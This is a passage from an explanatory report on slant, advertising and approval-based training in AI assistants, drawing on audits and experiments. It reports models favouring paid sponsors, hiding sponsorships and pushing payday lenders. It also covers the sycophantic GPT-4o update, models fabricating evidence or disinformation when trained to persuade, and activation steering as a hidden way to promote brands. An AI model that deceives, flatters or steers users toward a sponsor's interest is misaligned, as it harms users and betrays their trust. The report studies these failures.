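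The opinion site Issues & Insights (2026) measured slant by counting false answers instead. In August it put 100 questions to the same four assistants, some designed to draw out falsehoods popular on the left and others those popular on the right. One question concerned child hunger in America, which the site believes the left exaggerates. The site judged 74 of the 400 answers false. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave more left-wing falsehoods than right-wing ones, and Grok did the opposite. This would be weak evidence by itself, since the site chose the questions and decided what was false, but each assistant leaned the same way in the May audit.

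### Accounts of the past

Slanted emphasis in an accurate historical summary may influence what readers think about the present. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues tested this with a preregistered experiment. They gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up departments of Ethnic Studies.

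Each participant read either Wikipedia's accounts or one of three versions by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to write as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it either liberal or conservative opinions to write from. All the versions were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions about related current issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored their opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

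| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Which readers moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | Readers as a whole, but no single group detectably |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | Liberals, moderates and conservatives |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | Mainly conservatives |

The default version matters most here because it is closest to what an ordinary user would get. Its effect was small, a difference of 0.10, equivalent to one reader in ten moving a single point. The effect was statistically significant for all readers together but not for liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a further analysis found moderate support for no effect within each group. That is hard to reconcile with the overall result, which should probably be treated as tentative until someone replicates it.

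The researchers deliberately chose obscure events. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that an event as familiar as the September 11 attacks would probably have shown no effect, because people already have firm views about it. GPT-4o's account left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but this comparison is limited because Wikipedia may have its own slant. However, Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to frame similar events, such as anti-union protests and race riots, in a liberal way by default.

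Experts who assessed AI accounts of 15 countries were more concerned about omissions. For *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026), specialists wrote short reference texts on 30 sensitive topics, such as caste in India and the military dictatorship in Argentina. Other experts then scored descriptions by eight free assistants from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone.

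The assistants did well on neutrality and tone nearly everywhere. Topics involving historical memory and corruption averaged 3.98 overall, a little below the 4.13 for social policy, and the main weakness was balance. The answers often outlined a dispute without explaining what it was about. On French secularism, for example, they described the constitutional principle and mentioned arguments over headscarves, but frequently omitted the laws of 2004, 2010 and 2021 that the arguments were about. Grok had the highest average of the eight assistants, 4.59.

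Some users ask for a false account of the past. Historical revisionism here means distorting the record to serve a political cause, and Holocaust denial is the best-known example. For *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), Ortu, Yook and colleagues collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, including cases of Nazi and Stalinist revisionism. For each event, they recorded the mainstream scholarly account and a revisionist one that a government or movement had promoted. They asked five models for eleven kinds of text, such as a newspaper article, a museum label or a policy brief. Three AI judges classified each text as closer to the scholarly account or the revisionist one.

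With neutral prompts, 11% to 32% of the texts were not accurate. When the prompt asked for the revisionist version, this rose to 81% to 97%. The models seldom resisted, but this part of the test largely measures whether they follow instructions. Someone who asks for a denialist speech and gets one has not been misled, although people who later hear it may be.

The results for neutral prompts are more relevant to ordinary users, and they mix slant with plain error. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals, and Soviet officials hid the disaster. When the researchers asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident of that year, one model described a dam failure that never happened, an error that does not serve the Soviet version of events. The five models tested were small or medium-sized and are no longer current, and no professional historians helped compile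 the events. The study is better evidence that models will write revisionist history on request than of how often current assistants do so unprompted.

### Explanations that do not involve money

The simplest explanation for slant is that the training text was already slanted, as in the Calder Steel example. Participants in the British trial moved towards progressive views after researching a topic, and they moved about as much with a search engine as with AI. Because the shift appeared with both tools, it may well come from the web pages behind them, or from the facts about the four topics.

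Gaps in the available text could explain some omissions in the same way. Dragomir and colleagues think assistants do better on countries and issues with plentiful, easily found documentation. They point to gay rights in Egypt, where decades of human rights reports seem to have produced detailed answers. Argentina doesn't fit this pattern, since it had one of the lower scores even though its dictatorship is well documented.

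Retrieval can cause similar problems after training. Suzgun and colleagues classified 1,497 errors and found that 71.5% arose because the assistant found nothing useful or the wrong source. All six models did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, and they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet when answering Hindi questions. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the assistants repeated the 10–12% given by English sources. An Indian reader then gets an account based on foreign sources, even though no one has paid for it.

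Preference training is another possible source of slant. In 2024 Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT studied reward models, which stand in for human raters. They trained some only to prefer true statements to false ones, and these models tended to score left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones, though no one in the experiment stood to earn anything from the lean. Existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences had a similar lean, which was stronger in larger models.

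Model size seems to affect error differently from slant. In the test of revisionism, the smallest model whose size is public, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, strayed from the scholarly account in 32% of its texts under neutral prompts, compared with 14% for a Qwen model more than four times as large. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training.) The two models differ in other ways, so size may not fully explain the gap. A company that saves money by giving free users a smaller model may well give them more mistakes, but not necessarily more slant.

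Few of these studies can separate such causes from commercial ones. The audits by Forum AI, the broadcasters, de la Fuente and colleagues, and Dragomir and colleagues describe what assistants wrote, which would look the same whatever the cause. Shu and colleagues varied what people read, and Luettgau and colleagues varied which tool people used, so both studies can show effects on users but not why a model is slanted. Fulay's team and Waight and colleagues, who studied state media, came closer because they controlled the training data. Their experiments show that slant can arise without a commercial motive, but they don't rule out commercial motives in the products people use.

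Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reduced perceived slant with a single prompt asking for neutrality, and a company could do the same. A company that leaves the slant in place might be profiting from it, but it might also not have noticed it or think its answers are already fair.

Some results bear more directly on commercial interests, and they are mixed. Forum AI looked for bias in favour of the technology industry and found no consistent pattern. For example, when it asked whether platforms should be legally responsible for what users post, none of the four assistants simply defended immunity. De la Fuente and colleagues found that Meta's Muse Spark was the only model inclined to cite social media, particularly Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. But its answers were no less accurate when it did so, and Grok never linked to Musk's network, X.

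The most explicit claim of a commercial motive comes from a study by States United. In February 2026, partway through the study, Google's AI search began to answer many election questions with a list of links instead of a written summary. The share of answers that mentioned a state's official election website fell from 55.6% to zero. When the researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed, its reply listed accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to monetise. That reply is poor evidence of Google's motives, because a model usually has no information about why its maker changed a product. Google's records of the decision would settle the question.

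## Do advertisements change the answers?

Whether advertising changes an AI assistant's answers depends a good deal on how the operator inserts it. The operator can place a labelled advertisement beside an answer the model has already written, work the advertisement into the text, or tell the model to favour a sponsor and leave the wording to it. ChatGPT's advertisements sit beside the answer. In the most thorough experiment, researchers told models to favour a sponsor, so its alarming results are weak evidence about ChatGPT. Another company could use the same technology differently, and reassuring findings about ChatGPT are weak evidence about what would happen then.

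### Advertisements beside the answer

OpenAI says it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and had extended them to more than 40 countries by the end of August. Only users of the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan see them. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the advertisements run on systems separate from the chat model, and that the model cannot access an advertisement unless a user chooses to share it.

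An advertiser supplies a headline, a short text, an image and a link. It can also add "context hints", OpenAI's term for descriptions of the conversations where the product may be relevant. A custom language model then interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation and runs an auction, as Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*.

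Qiu and Mei describe this as a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In the textbook version, the operator multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose someone asks about a leaking tap. A plumber bids $3 per click and has a relevance score of 0.8, while a furniture shop bids $4 and scores 0.5. The plumber wins with 2.4 to the shop's 2.0 and pays $2.50 per click, since 2.50 × 0.8 = 2.0.

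In this design the answer can affect the advertisement, because the advertising system may use the conversation, including the model's responses if the user has switched on personalisation. OpenAI promises "answer independence", meaning that advertisements do not affect the answers. Keeping the systems separate makes this promise more credible, since a model can hardly favour an advertiser it has no information about.

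Even if advertisements are kept separate, advertising could still change the answers more slowly, through training. If a company trained its chat model on records of which answers had led to clicks, the model could learn to write answers that sell, even if it was never shown an advertisement. OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, but outsiders have to take this on trust. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users cannot check for subtle changes without access to the training data or the later fine-tuning.

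The format of advertisements may also change. In August OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with ChatGPT's users. The Next Web (2026), citing Business Insider, reported that OpenAI was already working with the advertising company Smartly on advertisements that can reply to the user. Such advertisements would presumably need a model given the sponsor's instructions. Users would then see a sponsored model's replies in a labelled box within ChatGPT, even if ChatGPT's ordinary answers stayed independent.

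### Advertisements inside the answer

Researchers have proposed auctioning places within the text of an answer. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Feizi and colleagues, who treat this as running an auction and then modifying the output.

In such a system, a user might ask for help planning a week in Lisbon, and three hotels might bid for a mention. The operator uses a model to draft a separate version of the answer mentioning each hotel. For each version, software estimates how likely the user is to click and how much the mention worsens the answer. The operator combines these estimates with the bids and shows the user the version with the highest score.

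How much an advertisement changes an answer depends a good deal on when it is inserted. If the model finishes the answer first and the operator then adds one labelled sentence, the rest of the text stays the same. If the model writes the answer around the hotel that won the ad placement, the payment can also affect which districts the answer recommends and whether it mentions noise.

Readers seem to be poor at noticing such advertisements. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its answers and tested it on 179 people. Participants struggled to spot the advertisements, and rated answers more highly when they contained unlabelled advertisements. Once the researchers told them about the advertisements, they found the practice manipulative and trusted the answers less. Adding the advertisements lowered the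 model's scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%, so ordinary quality tests would probably not reveal them either.

This is a reason to be cautious about using satisfaction to measure harm. OpenAI reported in March that its pilot had no impact on consumer trust metrics. That would be expected if the answers were independent of the advertising, but the participants in Tang and colleagues' study were also content until someone told them about the advertisements. Similar caution applies to *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences among advertisements in AI responses. An operator could use such preferences to make advertisements less irritating, which might also make them harder to notice.

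AI agents carry out tasks by calling outside software, which makes it harder to distinguish an advertisement beside an answer from one inside it. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that supply tools to agents and put advertisements in the results. The model reads these results before it writes its answer, so the advertisements become part of its evidence even if the assistant's operator sold no advertising.

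### Instructions to favour a sponsor

The simplest way for an operator to sell influence over an answer is to use a sentence in the system prompt to name the sponsors and ask the model to promote them. The operator then has no separate advertisement to label. The model determines when a sponsor is mentioned, how warmly it is described and what is said about the alternatives.

The most far-reaching proposal does without the sentence. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, and researchers can sometimes find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a particular idea. They can then push the model along that direction while it writes, a technique called activation steering. If *h* is the model's internal state and *v* is the direction for a brand, the operator replaces *h* with

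$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

where λ sets the strength of the push. In an auction, the advertisers' bids would determine λ. A higher bid might buy a model that thinks of the brand a little more readily in every conversation, including ones about history or politics. Nobody who read the system prompt would find anything wrong.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider activation steering attractive to operators because it costs very little to run. However, someone must first find the direction inside the model for each sponsor. Their experiments used only instructions in prompts.

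### How models treated a sponsor

Wu and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Washington, identified seven ways in which a sponsor's interests can conflict with a user's. They borrowed from linguistics the idea that a cooperative speaker is truthful, relevant and clear, and gives the right amount of information. They then tested whether models still met this standard when they also had to serve a sponsor. The results below come from the April 2026 version of the paper, which they revised in August.

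In the main experiment, the system prompt made the model a booking assistant for a travel website with airline sponsors. A user asked for a flight, and the model could see two with comparable schedules. The sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Wu and colleagues tested 23 models, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and apparent wealth of the user. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

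The other experiments covered the remaining conflicts. In one, the user had already chosen a flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. In another, the user wanted help with a maths problem and the sponsors sold study aids. In the last, a user in financial trouble asked for advice and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term, very expensive loans.

| What the model did | How often |
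|---|---|
| Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Grok 4.1 Fast 83%, Claude 4.5 Opus 28% |
| Raised a sponsored flight when the user had chosen another | Grok 4.1 Fast 100%, GPT-5.1 up to 94% |
| Described the sponsored flight more favourably than the chosen one* | Grok 4.1 Fast about 95%, Claude 4.5 Opus close to 0% |
| Left out the price* | 21% on average |
| Left out that the flight was sponsored* | 65% on average |
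| Promoted a study aid after solving the problem itself | Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, Claude 4.5 Opus 25%, GPT-5.1 0% |
| Suggested a payday lender | Claude 4.5 Opus 0–1%, every other model above 60% |

\* Among answers that raised the sponsored flight.

Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights' prices, durations or stopovers in any model's answers. The models favored the sponsor through what they mentioned, praised and left out. This is the same kind of distortion as in the Calder Steel example.

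A model that rarely favors a sponsor may still fail to disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the models least willing to recommend the sponsored flight, and it almost never praised that flight above the user's choice. But when it mentioned the flight, it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time. A user who received a fair comparison would still not have known that the website had a stake in the outcome.

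The researchers shuffled which airlines were sponsors, so the sponsors' names cannot explain these results. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models favour well-known brands in their recommendations even without sponsorship, which would otherwise have been a serious problem here.

### Richer users, dearer flights

The models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users whose jobs and circumstances suggested wealth, and 48.6% of the time to users who seemed poor. Letting a model reason before it answered widened the gap, lowering the rate by about 9 percentage points for poorer users and raising it by about 17.5 for richer ones.

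To find out why, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the website's commission, then fitted the model's choices to a formula. Let *c*ₛ be the price of the sponsored flight, *c*ₙ the price of the other, *w* the user's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight are

$$\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r c_s$$

where α is the model's basic lean towards the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the user's loss, and γ is the weight it gives to the commission. If the sponsored flight costs $700 more, the fraction is −0.1 for a user with $7,000 and −0.01 for one with $70,000. With a positive β, the extra cost counts ten times as much against the sponsor when the user is the poorer one.

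Most models responded to the user's loss, and less consistently to the commission, so they were not simply maximising the website's income. They strongly favoured the sponsor, but less so, to varying degrees, when the user stood to suffer. When the user had only enough money for the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average.

Telling the model whose interests to put first helped in many cases but not reliably. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer's interests. Rewording the original sponsorship prompt made no detectable difference to the results.

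### Does the result hold up?

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on two older OpenAI models from the original study. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the alternative $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to 81% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-4o recommended it 45% of the time, well below what the original results imply. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime.

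The results for payday loans were even worse than before. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted promotions with a keyword search, which would also count a warning against a lender. They estimated the overcount at below 2% after reading 30 replies, which is too few to establish so small a figure. Even with a much larger error, though, the rate would still be very high.

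The replication also shows how easily errors in judging can distort these measurements. In both studies, another language model judged most of the answers. In their first attempt, Maier and colleagues gave this judge too little room to reason, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% when they expected about 65%. In another early run, the judge had access to the tested model's private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user. This reduced the measured rate of concealment from about 96% to 3%. Other percentages in this literature may contain similar errors.

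When users asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open-weight models and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models. This probably works because the table puts the two prices side by side. An equivalent defence is harder to imagine for a question about a strike or a tax reform, where the user does not know which columns to ask for.

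The researchers explicitly encouraged all these models to favour sponsors. The experiments therefore show what happens if a company sells influence through the system prompt, but they are not evidence that OpenAI, Google or any other company has done so. They also tested questions about flights, loans and homework. The researchers could use the price of a flight to calculate exactly what the user lost, but few political or historical questions have such a clear measure. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones that Wu and colleagues tested, and results differed greatly between companies' models, so the particular percentages are probably a poor guide to current products.

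The more durable finding is that the technique usually works. Most of the models did what the sponsor wanted without telling the user.

### Do ChatGPT's advertisers appear in its answers?

The best public data on the live product come from SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing tools. It put 50,006 commercial prompts to ChatGPT in the United States on 23 July (Deda 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). Advertisements appeared on 12,974 of them, always below the answer. ChatGPT cited the advertiser's website in 3.63% of these answers and named the brand in 4.44%. It cited the exact page the advertiser was promoting only 12 times.

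These figures are good evidence against the crudest form of influence, in which buying an advertisement normally buys a mention as well. Search Engine Land's *Study* went further and concluded that an advertisement does not appear to make a brand significantly more likely to feature in the answer. The overlap alone cannot show that, because it has to be compared with how often ChatGPT would have named the same companies if they had not advertised. If that rate were 2%, advertising would have more than doubled their mentions, and if it were 8%, advertising would have reduced them.

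The second possibility makes some sense because, as with Brin and Page's airline, a company that appears in the answer for free has less need to pay for the space below it. A low overlap could therefore reflect either commercial distortion or independence.

Mismatched advertisements also lower the overlap between advertisements and answers. About one in seven advertisements was no closer to the user's question than one picked at random, and an answer about dating apps would be unlikely to mention a clothing shop. Counting names and links also can't detect when an answer omits a product's faults or makes a whole category of spending sound sensible.

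A high overlap would be just as hard to interpret. In Google's AI Mode, the advertiser's website was among the answer's sources for 11.53% of advertisements, about three times the rate in ChatGPT. Google may be better at matching advertisements to the subject. Well-known companies are also likely both to advertise and to appear in answers without paying.

Deda notes that the same prompt can bring up an advertisement in one session but not in another, so researchers could compare answers more directly than the overlap allows.

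### Who sees the advertisements

People on lower incomes may see more advertisements on ChatGPT. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss this in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, a Brookings Institution article based on *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, a study they published in August with Ro Encarnación. They created 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up, and ran more than 127,000 conversations from 335 prompts. They collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

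That is about one advertisement for every 35 conversations, far fewer than the one in four that SE Ranking found with commercial prompts. The odds of seeing an advertisement fell by 2% for every additional $1,000 of median household income. If this relationship holds over a wide range, an account from a neighbourhood with a median income $50,000 higher would have about 36% of the odds (0.98⁵⁰). The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

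The study cannot explain the income pattern. Advertisers may have chosen certain areas, or the simulated conversations may have differed in ways that attracted different advertisements. The study found that the advertisements were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI promises. If that separation broke down, the poorest users would be the most exposed, because paid plans above Go carry no advertisements and poorer accounts seem to see more of them. Wu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their flight experiment, where richer users got worse advice, but that experiment measured how a model treats users once it has a sponsor.

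### Politics and history

OpenAI tries to keep advertising away from politics. Its *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on 20 November, prohibit advertisements for or against candidates, parties, public policies or positions on contested social issues. Governments may not advertise at all. OpenAI also rules out advertisements in conversations that involve political advocacy, persuasion or campaigning, or that centre on armed conflicts or contentious social issues.

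A passing reference to a sensitive subject does not necessarily exclude a conversation from carrying advertisements. A neutral question about how a tax works, or why a strike ended in 1934, is not obviously advocacy or persuasion, although OpenAI says more broadly on its help page that advertisements may not appear near politics. The rules can also change quickly. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes between March and mid-August.

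SE Ranking found advertisements on 28.76% of the prompts in the "News & Politics" category. These data do not clearly show that OpenAI broke its own rule, because many of these prompts were about newspaper and newsletter subscriptions. For example, a user who asked about subscribing to the *Star-Ledger*, a New Jersey newspaper, saw an advertisement for a Texas electricity company, which was a poor match for the question but not a political one.

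Ordinary advertisers still have political interests when political advertisements are banned. A carmaker cannot use ChatGPT to campaign against emissions rules, but it can advertise cars there, and it has an interest in how ChatGPT describes those rules and the company's own past. In Ellman and Germano's model of newspapers, such an advertiser makes reporting less accurate by threatening to withdraw its advertisements.

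The threat is more credible when a company depends heavily on a few advertisers. OpenAI has tens of thousands, which should protect it, but they are not equally important. In SE Ranking's sample, the comparison site BestMoney accounted for at least 13.56% of all advertisements, and Booking.com for 62.57% of those in travel. However, advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue, so even a large advertiser has limited power over the company as a whole.

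Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) asked in January whether a model might slant a political answer towards a party that had paid its maker. None of these studies tested that, or whether any advertising changes what an assistant writes about politics or history. A researcher could adapt Wu and colleagues' method fairly easily by running the Calder Steel comparison with a real sponsor that has a well-documented strike or oil spill in its past.

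## What happens when models are trained to please?

Preference training can make an assistant drift towards answers that suit its customers' beliefs, even if nobody at the company wants this to happen.

Suppose a user suspects that large numbers of noncitizens voted in an election and asks an assistant about it. The assistant could say plainly that this did not happen, or it could say that many people share the concern and that investigators have found no evidence of *widespread* fraud. If the user gives the second answer a thumbs-up, training on that rating makes similar answers slightly more likely. One rating has little effect, but if users prefer the softer answer even slightly more often, thousands of ratings push the model toward it. A thumbs-up shows that the answer pleased the user, but not whether it did so because it was true or because it was what they wanted to hear.

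Developers therefore combine approval with other signals, such as whether an answer is correct. In the simplest case, the reward for an answer is

$$R = (1 - w)A + wL$$

where *A* is its score for accuracy, *L* is how much users like it, and *w* is the weight on liking. Suppose the plain answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for liking, while the softer one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With *w* at 0.4, the plain answer earns slightly more (0.74 against 0.72). With *w* at 0.5, it earns less (0.70 against 0.75). These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest change in the weights can reverse which answer the training rewards.

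User approval can also determine which model reaches the public. Before a release, a company typically runs an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Releasing the version that scores better favours agreeable models, even if approval played no part in their training.

Usage also brings in money, through subscriptions and, on free plans, advertisements. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation syndicated in Khaleej Times, quotes OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong as saying that the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That may be right, but the figures don't distinguish users who return because ChatGPT is useful from those who return because it always takes their side.

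### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described one case where this went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

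According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of more recent data, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not publish a test of the ratings reward alone, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

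OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It later called its decision to go with the users "the wrong call".

The New York Times, quoted in the blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, reported that engineers had built many candidates for the April update. In these tests, users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. If so, the company had a measure of commercial success that favoured the more agreeable model.

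This is the best-documented case of user approval making a commercial assistant worse. It is weaker evidence about politics and history, since OpenAI did not say in its account whether answers on those subjects changed. It also does not show that anyone chose revenue over accuracy. OpenAI reversed the update within days. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it will block a launch over such problems even when A/B tests look good.

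A less reassuring remedy appears in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help when users tire of flattery or notice that it led them to a bad decision. It would do much less about a pleasing but false account of a distant war, because users may never find out that it is false.

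### Competing for an audience

OpenAI's update changed several things at once, but an experiment can isolate the effect of training on approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, Stanford researchers El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The title is their name for competitive success gained by sacrificing good behaviour.

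The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The models were told to stay truthful.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies. Each simulated person read two messages about the same item, wrote down some thoughts and picked a favourite. El and Zou used these responses to train the model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the less popular message and trained the model to write more like the one most of the audience preferred. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience members had thought.

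Both methods worked, but the gains were small. With 50% representing a tie, models trained with text feedback beat their untrained versions in 53.2% of contests in sales, 54.0% in elections and 55.0% in social media.

El and Zou measured misbehaviour by having GPT-4o compare each message with its source and flag certain problems. People who checked 100 of these labels mostly agreed with them, although GPT-4o missed more of the posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour. The table gives the share of messages GPT-4o flagged.

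| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Relative change with text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | +11.9% |
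| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% | +8.5% |
| Disinformation in social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% | −28.9% |
| Unsafe encouragement in social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | +16.3% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% | +39.8% |

The 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts attracts the most attention. Flagged posts rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. That is a real increase, but more than 95% of the posts still passed. Llama's rate on the same task fell but remained higher than Qwen's.

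Some of the flagged messages also contained fairly mild problems. One post gave the death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, as 80 when the article said at least 78. A sales pitch described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. The populism category covered language such as "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", which is divisive but not a factual error in the same sense. Counting it as misbehaviour is a political judgement, which El and Zou defend at some length.

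The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look more consistent than it was. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama trained with text feedback and the second from Qwen trained by rejection fine-tuning. Within a single model, success and misbehavior did not always rise together. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches won only 0.08 percentage points more often, yet its misrepresentation rose by more than half. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell.

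### Would real people choose the same messages?

El and Zou tested one of their trained models on people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same as the simulated audience's 55.9%. Chance would very rarely produce such a result.

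This suggests that a company can please real customers by training a model on artificial ones. It does not show that people preferred the deceptive pitches, because GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches as misrepresentation. People may have liked the trained model's pitches because they were better written. El and Zou did not run the test for election statements or social media posts, where false claims would matter more for public debate.

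Simulated audiences also cannot look anything up. A real reader might know how many people died in Quetta and think less of the post. El and Zou acknowledge that real feedback might reduce the problem for this reason. When they repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, education, income and similar facts instead of biographies, the effects were weaker. Populism and misrepresentation still rose, by 19.3% and 18.0% on average. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

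The closest thing to a replication appeared a year later and found a much larger effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and a larger one played the juror. The prosecutor had three turns to argue for a conviction from a fixed list of evidence, and its reward was essentially the change in the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty.

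With a stubborn juror, who started at a 10% probability of guilt, the trained models raised that probability by 86 percentage points. Before training, they had raised it by 49 and 37 points. The number of claims they invented also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. In one case, Francis Smith was accused of murdering Thomas Millwood in 1804 during a scare about a ghost in Hammersmith. A prosecutor model added that nobody had reported a ghost on the night of the killing, which was not in the evidence.

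Fabrication was more common when the juror was harder to convince. The smaller model ended up inventing evidence in nearly every trial when trained against a stubborn juror, compared with 73% of trials against a neutral one. Honest methods such as logical argument also tended to go with larger changes in belief, but the models were rewarded for success whether it was honest or dishonest. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their own inventions, so some of the fabrication was probably confusion rather than deliberate deceit.

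Wei and colleagues then changed the reward. Leaving out a small bonus for correct formatting, it became

$$r = (\mu_3 - \mu_0) - 0.3\,k$$

where μ₀ and μ₃ are the juror's belief before the first turn and after the third, and *k* is the number of different kinds of misconduct in the argument. A prosecutor that moved the juror from 0.1 to 0.9 with two kinds of misconduct would earn 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. An honest one that moved the juror only to 0.4 would earn 0.3.

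This penalty cut misconduct by more than half, but the models became about a quarter more persuasive than at the start, a much smaller gain than they made without the penalty. Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, and distortion of the facts was harder to remove. A company that used such a penalty to make its models more honest would therefore give up some of the persuasiveness it was training for.

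### When the audience is human

A company trains a model to persuade so that it will change users' minds, whereas a flattering model leaves their opinions as they were. Both kinds of training reward the model's effect on users rather than its accuracy. The best evidence on persuasion comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. The study was published in *Science* that December, but the figures below come from the July preprint.

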